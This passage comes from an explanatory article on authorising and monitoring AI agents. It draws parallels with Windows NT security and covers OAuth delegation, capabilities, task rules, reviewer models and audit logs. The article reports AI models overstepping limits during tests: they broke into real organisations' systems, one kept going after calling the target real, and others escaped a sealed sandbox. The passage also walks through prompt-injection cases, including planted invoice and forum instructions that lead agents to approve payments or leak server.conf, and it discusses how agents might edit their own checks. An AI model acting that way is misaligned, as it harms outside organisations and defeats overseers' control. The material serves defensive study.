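4. The payment service checks the signature, audience, expiry time and scope. It also checks its own records to make sure that Maria may prepare payments, and then prepares them.

Suppose one of the invoices contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant tells the payments agent to approve the payments as well. The payment service refuses, because approval is not in the scope.

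That refusal depends on how the authorisation server calculated the scope in step 3. If it had compared only Maria's rights with the payments agent's, the scope would have included approval, since both have that right. The assistant could then have got payments approved by asking an agent with more authority. To prevent this, the server has to compute *U* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂, where *G*₁ is the assistant's set of rights and *G*₂ is the payments agent's.

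RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to do so. It leaves the scope to the server's policy, and it directs services to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. An investigator can therefore use the nested `act` fields to find out that the assistant was involved, but the assistant's limits apply to later steps only if the server has already built them into the scope.

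The payments agent could also skip the exchange and call the payment service with its own autonomous OAuth token. This is easier to program, but the token would not link the request to Maria, and the service would allow everything in *G*₂, including approval.

Even when every exchange works correctly, the payment service receives permission to prepare payments but not Maria's actual request, which was limited to this month's suppliers. Since 2023, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests has let a token specify a particular payee and amount, but somebody still has to derive those details from what Maria said. The chain of actors also doesn't show whose words led to the call. If the attacker's invoice changes a supplier's bank account number, the payment service receives the false number in a correctly signed request on Maria's behalf.

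### Work on standards

Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing methods to agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply standards such as OAuth, and asked for comments. The paper doesn't impose any requirements.

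The IETF's OAuth working group has been drafting two additions that would help with chains like Maria's. One defines transaction tokens, short-lived signed credentials that would preserve the user's identity and the details of the original request as it passes between services inside one organisation. The other combines existing OAuth methods to carry a user's identity from one organisation to another.

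A 2025 proposal specifically for AI agents would name the agent on the user's consent screen and record it in the resulting OAuth token, so that Maria would agree to a particular agent and not just to the application running it. The proposal was an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone may make and which doesn't imply the IETF's support.

### Capabilities as an alternative

In the designs described so far, each service identifies the requester and then looks up what that party may do. In a capability system, the kind Hardy recommended after the Tymshare incident, the service checks only whether the requester holds a valid capability for the resource.

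Maria's assistant might hold a capability to read all of this year's invoices. When it needs help with invoice 4417, it creates a narrower capability that permits reading only that invoice and expires at 17:00, and gives it to a helper agent. The helper doesn't need an account, and no administrator has to edit an ACL. If an attacker takes over the helper through a hidden instruction, they gain access to only that invoice.

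Windows handles, which a launcher can pass to an agent, work a little like this, but only on one machine. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues, mostly at Google, published macaroons, a design for networks. A macaroon is a credential, and any holder can add restrictions to it that later holders cannot remove.

It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a text to produce a code that nobody can calculate without the key. The service has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with an identifier and this code:

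*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "invoice 4417 only")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "until 17:00")

The assistant gives the helper the identifier, the two restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. When the helper presents them, the service starts from *K*, recalculates each code in turn, compares the last one with *s*₂ and checks that the request meets both restrictions. To delete "until 17:00", the helper would need *s*₁, the code that matches the shorter list, and it can't calculate *s*₁ from *s*₂. The assistant can delegate this way without contacting the service, whereas OAuth token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server each time.

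This ease of narrowing is the best argument for capabilities in systems of agents. A main agent may create dozens of helpers, some lasting only a few seconds, and giving each its own ACL entries would be slow and leave many entries to clean up. Capabilities also prevent the laundering of authority in the payments example, as long as agents use only the references they receive with a request. If the assistant has no capability to approve payments, it can't pass one on. The payment could then be approved only if the payments agent used its own capability, which is the same mistake as a service failing to impersonate its client.

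ACLs are better than capabilities for finding out who has access. An administrator can read the list on the salary file, but with capabilities she might have to search every program that could hold a reference to it. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this problem in 1975, along with the difficulty of revoking a capability and controlling its spread. An ACL doesn't completely control the spread of access either. If the assistant may read a file and talk to another agent, it can read the file on that agent's behalf, even if the agent isn't on the list.

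Language models add a risk of theft. A macaroon is a piece of text that anyone who holds it can use, unless a restriction ties it to a particular user. If the model can see the macaroon, a hidden instruction can lead the model to include it in an email. The software that runs the agent should therefore store the capability and show the model only a name for it, such as "invoice 4417", just as FIDES shows its planner a variable's name instead of its contents. Most OAuth tokens need the same protection.

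A pure capability also doesn't record who is using it or for whom. A company that has to explain payments to an auditor will probably need identities anyway. The two models can be combined fairly easily. The company uses identities and the intersection rule to limit what Maria's assistant may do, and the assistant gives each helper a narrow capability within that limit.

### Taking authority back

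Suppose Maria moves from the finance department to sales at noon. How soon she and her agents lose access depends on what the administrator changes:

| Change at noon | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Remove her entry from a file's DACL | The next time one of her programs opens the file |
| Remove her from the finance group | After her next logon, when the LSA builds a new token |
| Withdraw one of an agent's OAuth permissions | When the agent next obtains an OAuth token |
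| Disable the agent's identity in Entra | Immediately for new OAuth tokens, but existing ones may work until they expire |

The group change can take the longest to take effect, because Maria's token keeps her old groups and privileges until she logs on again. If she leaves an agent running on a PC for two weeks without logging off, the agent keeps the finance group's access to files on that PC throughout.

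OAuth tokens expire, in Entra usually after 60 to 90 minutes by default. Until then, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept an OAuth token even if the company has since withdrawn the agent's access, and an agent can make a great many calls in an hour. The service could instead check the OAuth token with the authorisation server on every call. Its information would then be up to date, but each call would be slower and work would stop if the server were unavailable. Issuing OAuth tokens that last only a few minutes is a compromise between the two. Entra also notifies some of Microsoft's services of urgent changes, such as a disabled user account, so that they can reject an OAuth token before it expires.

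Delegation makes revocation harder. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one OAuth token for another doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If the company revokes the assistant's token, the one that the payments agent has already obtained may continue to work. Systems can pass the revocation along the chain, but the standard doesn't require it.

### Tightening access during a task

Revocation usually follows a decision about a person or an agent, such as Maria's change of job. Microsoft now also wants to restrict an agent based on what happens during its current task. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced controls for this in October. According to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026), Microsoft reasons that an agent can behave in ways a company doesn't expect even if no attacker has compromised it,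 so the company shouldn't trust an agent just because it installed the agent itself.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three controls. Dynamic Permissions gives the agent authority for its assignment, only while the assignment lasts. The agent can't receive authority that the employee behind it lacks, which is the intersection rule again. Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses the agent's behaviour using signals from identity, data, devices, cloud services and networks. Dynamic Conditional Access uses that assessment to reduce the agent's access or require a person's approval.

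If Maria's agent opens a suspicious invoice, it could lose the right to change company data but keep the right to read it, so it could finish a summary but not alter a supplier's bank details. At the highest levels of risk, the company could isolate the agent or shut it down, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*. Maria could carry on working only because the agent runs under its own identity instead of hers, so the restrictions don't affect her access.

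This is closer to the history-dependent rules of FIDES and Tether than to anything in NT, but it relies on an estimate of risk instead of exact labels. An estimate can take into account behaviour that no rule covers, but it can also be wrong or come too late to stop a single harmful email. The restriction may also be slow to take effect. If the agent already holds an OAuth token that lets it change data, and the service doesn't check for updates, the agent may keep that right until the token expires.

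The controls are still at an early stage. Dynamic Agent Risk entered preview in November. Microsoft (2026) also began a preview that extends just-in-time access to agents, which lets an agent hold a powerful role temporarily. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, tried the new Dynamic Permissions pages that month and found they focused on detecting excessive permissions. Many types of resource were unsupported, and some applications returned only "Unable to check". The pages alone didn't demonstrate the whole process Microsoft had described, in which an agent receives permissions for an approved task and loses them afterwards.

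The preview also lets administrators list pairs of roles that one identity must not hold together. Bradley gives the example of a payment agent that may create invoices or approve payments, but not both, so the company would need two agents. This rule limits what each agent can do alone, but it doesn't stop Maria's assistant from asking one agent to create a false invoice and the other to approve it, unless the approving agent also checks where the invoice came from.

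## Who writes the rules, and who approves exceptions?

Somebody has to decide that no single agent may both create invoices and approve payments. A monitor can then enforce that rule, but it can't add a missing rule or detect one that allows too much.

### How people managed on Windows

On Windows NT, administrators set the LSA's policy and owners set the permissions on their own files. People often granted too much access, sometimes because they kept the Windows defaults. NT 4.0 gave the Everyone group full control of newly shared network folders by default, which Microsoft later reduced to read access. The tools were also hard to use. In a 2005 laboratory study, Maxion and Reeder compared the permissions window in Windows XP with one they had designed to prevent errors. Their version increased the number of correctly completed tasks by up to 300%.

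In 2007, Windows Vista added User Account Control (UAC), a way to approve exceptions. When an administrator logs on, the LSA builds two access tokens, one with full rights and one in which the Administrators SID is deny-only and most privileges are missing. Programs normally run with the weaker token. If a program needs more rights, Windows asks the administrator for approval before starting it with the full token. The prompt shows the program's name and publisher, but not what the program will do with its new rights.

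Microsoft reported in 2008 that people approved 89% of User Account Control prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack. Most programs that trigger these prompts are legitimate, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit. Windows 7 showed fewer prompts, partly because it let some of Microsoft's own programs gain full rights without one. Attackers soon found ways to run their own code through those programs.

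### Rules written in advance

Developers and administrators can write an agent's rules before it starts, in an MXC policy file or one of the policy languages for tool calls, but many don't. All the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) agreed that agents need limits, yet one said of the default mode, "I just use that."

When people do write rules, they often write broad ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Tom might add such a rule because he is tired of approving `python fix_links.py`.

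Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

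The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who had set no rules and reviewed every action individually approved 40%. The comparison is imperfect, because the rule-setters didn't see actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Still, writing rules didn't make this group stricter.

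A coding agent often works on a project that somebody else published, and the project can include settings files for the agent. Without limits on these settings, an attacker could publish a project that came with its own permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings cannot turn on automatic approval. If the settings would turn off permission checks altogether, the session starts with manual approval instead.

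### Rules taken from a recording

Listing every file a program needs is tedious, so some software has a learning mode that watches the program and writes the list. Microsoft includes a version called audit mode in MXC's October release. Tom runs a trusted tool once with the `--audit` option, and MXC records what the tool accesses and uses the recording to write a process-isolation policy.

The recording shows what the tool used, but not whether the tool needed it. Suppose Tom's link checker needs to read only the website folder, but also searches his personal documents for a settings file. The new policy will allow it to read those documents. If the tool contacts other websites only on the first of the month, a recording made on the 14th won't include network access, and the tool will fail two weeks later. Tom has to read the policy and correct it. He can also add denied paths, which MXC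 now enforces on Windows.

A recording suits a link checker better than it suits an agent, because the agent's model may take different steps the next time it receives the same request. Recording more runs would capture more of the steps the agent needs, but also more of its mistakes.

Microsoft warns developers never to use audit mode on untrusted code, because MXC turns off the sandbox for that run. A hostile program could do damage during the recording. It could also open every file it might want later, and so determine its own permissions.

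### Rules a model writes for each task

A language model can write the rules from the user's request, as in Progent. Some of the rules will be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that chose permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but granted more unnecessary permissions.

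An attacker may also influence the rules. Progent revises its policy as tool results arrive, so an instruction injected into those results can cause the model to widen the policy. *Trident* (2026) prevents this by having the rules written by a separate policy model that receives only the user's request, the administrator's policy and the tool descriptions. Its other two models, a planner and a data model, divide the work like the planner and the quarantined model in FIDES.

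The policy model doesn't receive the planner's requests for more access. Those requests may depend on what the data model found in an email, so whoever wrote the email could otherwise use them to push for a wider policy.

In Trident's main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and several requests. The user tells the agent to deal with them and pay from the team account. The policy has to allow a payment before anyone knows which company should receive it. The administrator has therefore written a template, which looks roughly like this:

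```
allow one payment of at most $5,000 to ACCOUNT
      if ACCOUNT comes from a vendor record on file
```

The task then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the agent reads the email, the policy model selects the template and sets a ceiling of one payment for the task. It may lower the $5,000 limit but not raise it.
2. The data model reads the email and chooses the sender from the list of vendors on file.
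3. The agent looks up that vendor's record. The monitor copies the account number from the record into the template, without using a model.
4. The agent pays the invoice, which uses up the permission.

If the email gives new bank details, the payment to that account fails because the account number didn't come from a vendor record. But no trusted record contains the amount, so it comes from the email, and a false figure could make the company overpay the real caterer by thousands of dollars.

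If the agent proposes something outside the task's rules but within the administrator's policy, such as a second payment for a damage fee, the monitor prompts the user for approval. The prompt shows the exact call and marks the untrusted parts. Approval allows that call once. The monitor blocks anything outside the administrator's policy without prompting the user, so even a user the attacker has fooled can't approve a payment to a stranger's account.

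The tests used four older models that attackers could still mislead and 45 tasks, in nearly all of which untrusted content determines part of the plan. Trident's agents completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks under attack and asked for approval about once per run.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% to 68.1% |
| Progent, every policy update approved | 7.0% to 41.8% |
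| Trident, every request approved | 3.4% to 4.8% |
| Trident, every request showing the attacker's call rejected | 0% |

On the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. With GPT-4.1, it also cost 3.8 times as much as Progent.

Trident provably limits how far untrusted text can steer the planner. The monitor counts each yes-or-no answer from the data model as one bit, so a budget of *b* bits lets an attacker choose among at most 2*ᵇ* courses of action. But typical runs used 24 bits or more, and 2²⁴ is almost 17 million. The budgets never took effect in the main tests, so the good results came from the rules, the simulated user and hiding the text.

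### What people approve

Real users are much less reliable than the one who rejects every harmful request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. To test how often people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

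The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than Tom would on his own PC. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts. Other evidence supports it, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell.

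Some approval prompts don't contain the information a person would need to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. When the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

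Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
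| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a great deal, but the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the volunteers were probably more alert than Anthropic's testers. A clearer display can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not more accurate.

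Asking users less often isn't enough either. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

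People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users probably reject many of those plans for poor quality rather than danger, but a plan at least lets them compare what the agent intends with what they wanted.

### A second model as the reviewer

Vendors have responded by asking people for approval less often. One method is to let commands run without a prompt if a sandbox contains them. This cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Codex and GitHub Copilot also use this method.

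The other method is to have a second model approve or block each action. Anthropic calls this auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores rules as broad as "allow anything in Python", because they would let commands skip the check.

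Anthropic ran the reviewing model on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers, and the model blocked 89% of them. In a separate test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the model missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents routine jobs, such as deleting old files, and recorded which actions went beyond what the user was entitled to change. The reviewing models approved 54% of these actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions.

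The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. In Yang and colleagues' test, an agent might delete a coworker's old files when the user had asked it to remove "stale" ones without saying whose. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. A stronger model didn't reliably help, since it wasn't given the rule either.

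Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The reviewers now missed only 8% to 26% of the same excessive actions and blocked 2% to 3% of the legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the 128 jobs with these sentences, none proposed an excessive action. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answers, but in real use somebody has to write them.

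### Two hundred calls

Suppose Tom's agent makes 200 tool calls in one run, and five are harmful. Let *A* be the number of harmful calls that the rules allow outright, *E* the number they refer to a reviewer, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate. The expected number of harmful calls that run is

*A* + *E* × *m*

The table uses the miss rates of Anthropic's testers (86.4%) and of the volunteers with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt (24.2%). The 32 prompts in the second row reflect the 84% reduction from sandboxing. The other prompt counts and the values of *A* and *E* are assumptions.

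| Rules | Prompts | *A* | *E* | Harmful calls that run, 86.4% missed | Harmful calls that run, 24.2% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 200 | 0 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Allow calls inside a sandbox, ask about the rest | 32 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, but also allow anything in Python | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Task rules that refuse three harmful calls and refer two | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

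The Python rule and the task rules produce about the same number of prompts, but the task rules let far fewer harmful calls run. The harmful call that runs inside the sandbox may do little damage, which the table doesn't show.

Tom would need almost two hours to review every call carefully, at 33.2 seconds for each of 200 prompts, but five and a half minutes to review ten. He would probably also judge the ten more accurately, although Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

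If a model reviews all 200 calls instead, Tom sees few or no prompts. With Anthropic's miss rate of 11%, an average of 0.6 harmful calls would run. If the calls are harmful only because they break a rule Tom never stated, the average would be 2.7 to 4.7 at the rates Yang and colleagues measured.

These averages overstate the protection if one harmful call is enough to leak Tom's passwords. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, a careful reviewer who has to judge all five harmful calls stops all of them only 25% of the time (0.758⁵). With the task rules, the reviewer has to judge only two, and the chance of stopping every harmful call rises to 57% (0.758²).

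## What does a separate security process protect, and what does its log show?

Task rules and reviewers protect Tom only if his agent can't edit the rules or switch off the reviewer. Windows similarly prevents ordinary programs from altering the SRM in the kernel, the LSA's separate process (LSASS), or the part of the registry where the LSA keeps its policy.

The SRM and LSASS also have to exchange messages without another program joining in. The *Windows Internals* chapter on security explains that each opens a connection point as Windows starts, and the other connects to it. Both then stop accepting connections, so a program that starts later can't pose as either of them.

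### Why LSASS needed more protection

LSASS checks passwords and saves people from retyping them. After Maria logs on to her company's network, LSASS keeps a hash of her password for older services and a Kerberos ticket for newer ones. For a few very old methods, it has to keep the password itself in a form it can decrypt. Anyone who can read these stored credentials may be able to act as Maria on other computers.

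Ordinary programs can't read the memory of LSASS, the Local Security Authority's process, but administrators normally have a debugging privilege that lets them open nearly any process, whatever its security descriptor. An attacker who gained administrator rights on one PC could therefore obtain credentials that worked on others. LSASS also loads authentication modules from other companies, and a faulty or malicious module has the same access to its memory as Microsoft's code.

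Since Windows 8.1, LSASS has been able to run as a protected process. According to Microsoft, unprotected processes then can't read its memory or insert code into it, and it loads only modules with a Microsoft signature. An administrator can store the setting in the computer's firmware, so that changing the registry no longer turns the protection off. The disadvantages are that unsigned modules stop working and nobody can attach a debugger to LSASS. Recent Windows 11 versions turn the protection on by default in new installations on suitable company PCs, but without the firmware lock.

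A protected process still depends on the kernel, and a flaw in any driver can expose it. Credential Guard, another Windows feature, therefore keeps the most valuable secrets in a second process, which a hypervisor isolates even from the normal kernel. Microsoft keeps this process small, with no device drivers and only a few signed program files. LSASS still communicates with the network, but it has to call the isolated process for operations that use the secrets.

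Credential Guard makes it much harder to copy Maria's credentials, but Microsoft notes that malware on her PC can still use the privileges that go with them. Similarly, if an agent's OAuth tokens are in a separate store that the model never sees, an injected instruction can't steal them, but it can lead the agent to make a harmful call, and the store will supply the token for that call.

### Can the agent change its own check?

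Suppose Tom keeps his agent's rules in a file in the website folder. The agent can edit that file with the tool it uses to edit pages, so it can change its own rules. Moving the file elsewhere helps unless the check runs inside the agent's own process and the agent can run code there. OpenAI warns that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, doesn't provide isolation by itself.

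A check that the agent can alter is not a reference monitor, however good its rules are. Measured against Anderson's three requirements, the main current designs compare as follows:

| Design | Can the agent alter the check? | What does the check cover? | What do people have to trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model's instructions | Text the agent reads can override them | Nothing reliably | The model |
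| Check inside the agent's program, such as Microsoft's toolkit | Yes, if the agent can run code in that process or edit its files | Calls that pass through it | The whole program and its libraries |
| Gateway that holds the tools' credentials, such as AgentCore | Not without a flaw in the gateway or access to its settings | Calls to the tools behind it | The gateway, its policy engine and the service that hosts them |
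| AppContainer set up by MXC | Not without a flaw in Windows or in the policy | Requests to open protected resources on one PC | The Windows kernel, its drivers and MXC |
| AgentBouncer | Not without a flaw in Linux or in AgentBouncer | Relevant system calls on one machine | The Linux kernel, a proxy and a language model |

Gateways and containers each meet the first two requirements fairly well for the actions they control, and a company can use both to cover more actions. None of these designs meets the third. A modern kernel is much larger than the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to verify. Agenra comes closest among the systems discussed so far, because proofs cover its monitor, but people still have to trust the Python code around it.

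With Credential Guard, Microsoft moved one critical job into a small, isolated part of Windows because it couldn't make the whole system small enough to verify. An agent's designers could likewise use a separate process to check each call against fixed rules, attach the credential and save a record. The model, the software that builds its prompts and the tools' own code would stay outside that process. People could test the isolated process much more thoroughly than the whole agent, but it would still depend on the hypervisor or kernel beneath it.

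### Four incidents with an open connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of finding a secret hidden on another machine. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

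| Model | What it did | What happened when signs emerged that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It described the company as real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | It repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
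| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth |

The models in Anthropic's tests didn't have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, because somebody had left the connection open. OpenAI had reported a different kind of failure on 21 July. Its models exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A more tamper-resistant sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's models, but it would have made no difference in Anthropic's tests if the connection had still been open. Even a perfectly verified monitor enforces only the policy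 it has, and only on traffic that passes through it.

Telling the models that they had no internet access did not restrict them, and it may have made matters worse because it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and to verify the sandbox before every evaluation.

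Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without an internet connection. They should confirm the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another one. For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to watch for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

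Tom can check his own configuration in a similar way. Before he starts his agent, he can run a harmless program in the same container and have it try to open a web page and write to server.conf. If either attempt succeeds, the policy file doesn't do what he thinks it does.

### How an access becomes a log entry

A log can reveal a mistake that Tom's test missed, if it records the right events and somebody looks at them. Windows records access to a file only when two settings call for it. The first is the audit policy, which the LSA stores and passes to the SRM whenever Windows starts or the policy changes. Auditing of access to files and other objects is off by default. The second is an entry in the file's SACL. An administrator might add this one to server.conf:

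```
SACL:
    Audit  S-1-1-0 (Everyone)   0x2   on failure
```

Like a DACL entry, it contains a SID and an access mask, but it affects only the log. Changing it requires SeSecurityPrivilege, which Tom's agent doesn't have. When the agent asks to write to the file, the record takes this route:

1. The SRM checks the request against the DACL and refuses it.
2. The SRM reads the SACL. The entry applies because the agent's token contains the Everyone SID, the request includes the right to write, and the result was a refusal.
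3. The SRM creates an audit record and queues it for LSASS. It sends a short record as a message and puts a longer one in memory that both can read.
4. LSASS adds details, such as information that identifies the process more fully, and sends the record to the event logger.
5. The event logger writes it to the security log.

The agent supplies only the request in this record, so it can't leave the record out or describe its action more favourably. Since Windows 8, the record has included the reason for the decision, usually the ACL entry that caused it. If Windows grants a request that Tom expected it to refuse, he can see which permission to correct.

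An administrator can define a global SACL for the whole file system instead of setting one on every file. It applies in addition to the files' own entries, which can't override it.

### What Windows records

Each type of event has a number. Event 4624 records a successful logon. Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on* explains that this event appears on the computer where the session begins, even if the person is elsewhere. EventSentry's *Event ID 4624* lists the event's fields. Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* describes event 4688, which records a new process.

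File access can produce two events. Event 4656 records a request for a handle and whether Windows granted it. Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object* describes the second event, which records the use of a right. Windows has a separate event for this because a grant doesn't prove that the program then did anything.

| Event | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 4624, logon | Account and SID, type of logon, logon ID, source address, authentication package |
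| 4688, new process | Accounts involved, program, parent program, process ID, integrity level, whether the token has full administrator rights |
| 4656, handle requested | Account, logon ID, process, file, rights requested, result and reason |
| 4663, right used | Account, logon ID, process, file, handle ID, rights used |

These events are most useful together. If Tom finds an unwanted change to a page, he can look for a 4663 event with that file's name. He may then be able to use its handle ID to find the original request, its process ID to find the program and its parent, and its logon ID to find the session in which the program ran.

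These events are less useful for telling an agent from its user. When an agent runs under Tom's restricted token, the events still list his account. Event 4656 records how many restricting SIDs the token has, but not which ones. A count above zero suggests that the request came from a confined program. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* sets a higher standard, that all of an agent's actions should be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". A separate agent account meets this standard for local files, and the tags Microsoft has announced could meet it for agents in the user's own session.

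### When Windows can't write to the log

If the log is full, an attacker's actions may leave no trace. The C2 rating required a way to prevent this, so Microsoft added a setting that stops the computer when Windows can't record a security event. Microsoft says only administrators can log on after such a halt. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft's *4906(S): The CrashOnAuditFail value has changed* says that Windows always logs a change to it, even if auditing of policy changes is off.

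Few companies would want to use this setting on an ordinary PC, even though leaving it off risks losing evidence. Microsoft's page on the setting, *Audit*, warns that an attacker could fill the log to force a shutdown, and that the sudden halt could damage data.

An agent's gateway can make the same choice with much less disruption. If it can't save a record, it can refuse the next tool call, which stops one agent and leaves the rest of the computer running. The gateway should save the proposed call and its decision before the tool runs, then add the result. If the system crashes in between, the log will contain a call with no recorded result, and an investigator will know to check what happened.

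### The same action in two records

Suppose Tom asks his agent to fix a link on his help page. The agent looks for the correct address on a web forum, where an attacker has planted an instruction to paste server.conf into the page. The agent may read the configuration and edit the page, so Windows allows both. If Tom has set an inheritable audit entry on the website folder, the security log will contain an event like this:

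```
Event:          4663
Time:           14:02:11
Account:        S-1-5-21-2318445812-3516008893-216915059-1002 (Tom)
Logon ID:       0x4a21c
Object:         C:\site\help.html
Handle ID:      0x1bc
Access:         WriteData (0x2)
Process:        0x1f40, C:\Tools\agent.exe
```

The event is accurate, but it would look the same if the agent had repaired the link and done nothing else. A fuller record of the agent's action might look like this:

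```
Time:           14:02:11
User:           Tom
Agent:          website agent, run 318
Task:           "Fix the broken link on the help page"
Tool:           write_file
Arguments:      path = C:\site\help.html
                content = 2,481 bytes, stored separately
Data sources:   Tom's request               trusted
                C:\site\help.html           trusted
                post on an outside forum    untrusted
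                C:\server\server.conf       sensitive
Rule applied:   allow write_file in C:\site
Approval:       not required
Outcome:        file written
Windows event:  4663, process 0x1f40, handle 0x1bc
```

The log shows an investigator that the agent read an untrusted post and a file of passwords, neither of which the task needed, before it wrote to a public page. It also shows which rule to change.

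The fields are close to the minimum OpenAI recommends, which includes the person behind the task, the agent, the tool and destination, any approvals, the policy decision and the actual effect. OpenAI also recommends linking agent records to existing security logs. The last line does this, so Tom can compare the gateway's records with those from Windows. If Windows logged a write by the agent's process and the gateway has no matching call, the agent probably bypassed the gateway.

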